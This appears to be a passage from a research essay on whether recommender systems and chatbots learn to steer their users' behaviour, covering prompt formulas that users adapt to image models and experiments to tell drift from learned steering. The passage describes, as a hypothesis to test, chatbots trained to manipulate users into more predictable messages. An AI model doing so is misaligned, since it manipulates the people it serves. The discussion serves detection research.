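A simulation can't show whether any real recommender has learned to change its audience. On a real site, a narrower audience or rising click rates would be weak evidence, because both could also happen if moderate users left. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people, including those who leave, and randomly assign some to a feed that doesn't learn from clicks.

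### People who adapt to the machine

People may also make the world more predictable on purpose, so that machines can operate in it. Pezzulo and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss robots that learn passively from human data. They write that, in addition to redesigning homes, factories and roads, we might adapt our exchanges with AI systems to the statistical regularities those systems handle reliably. For example, a person might learn to say "cup, left shelf" because a robot tends to respond incorrectly to longer requests.

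They present this as a possible drawback of passive training, but users of image generators seem to have done something like it already. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that the prompts in a large collection became more formulaic and repetitive over time, especially after February 2024. Some popular image models had learned from pictures labelled with a fixed system of tags, so users got better results by writing those tags than by describing the picture in their own words.

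Here users change their language because doing so gets them better results. The model needn't learn anything from its influence on them, and no developer has to keep a model because of that influence. If developers train the next model on those prompts, the training would add drift to a change that users had started. The result could look very much like steering, since people would be writing what the model predicts best, but it would have happened because of what people wanted from the model.

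### Telling a side effect from steering

Researchers would first need to establish whether people's own language has changed. Supervised handwritten exams would be useful because students write them without a chatbot. Researchers could take answers of equal length to similar questions from before and after 2022, and measure how well a model trained only on older text predicts them. If web pages had become more predictable but exam answers hadn't, the change on the web would probably come from text that models wrote or edited.

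If people had changed, researchers would still need to find out whether training had rewarded a model for changing them. They could test this with a version of Krueger and colleagues' context swapping. A developer would give each of several copies of one chatbot its own group of users. Half of the copies would train on their own users' messages, and the other half would each train on messages from a different group. Drift should make messages more uniform by about the same amount in both halves. If messages became clearly more uniform in the half where each copy trained on the effects of its own replies, that would point to selection or steering. The groups would have to stay similar, since swapping failed on the simulated news site when the user groups became too different.

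To separate steering from selection, the developer would keep every copy instead of discarding the worst. Researchers could then examine what each copy had learned to prefer. They would collect pairs of replies that people rate as equally helpful, show one of each pair to randomly chosen users, and measure how well a fixed model predicted the users' next messages. Some replies would make the next message easier to predict, perhaps by ending with a yes-or-no question.

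A chatbot might favour such replies for reasons other than steering, such as having learned that clear questions are polite. But if the preference grew over several rounds of training in copies that trained on the effects of their own replies, and not in copies that trained on other groups' messages, that would be good evidence of learned steering. Only developers have the conversation logs and the control over training needed to test this.
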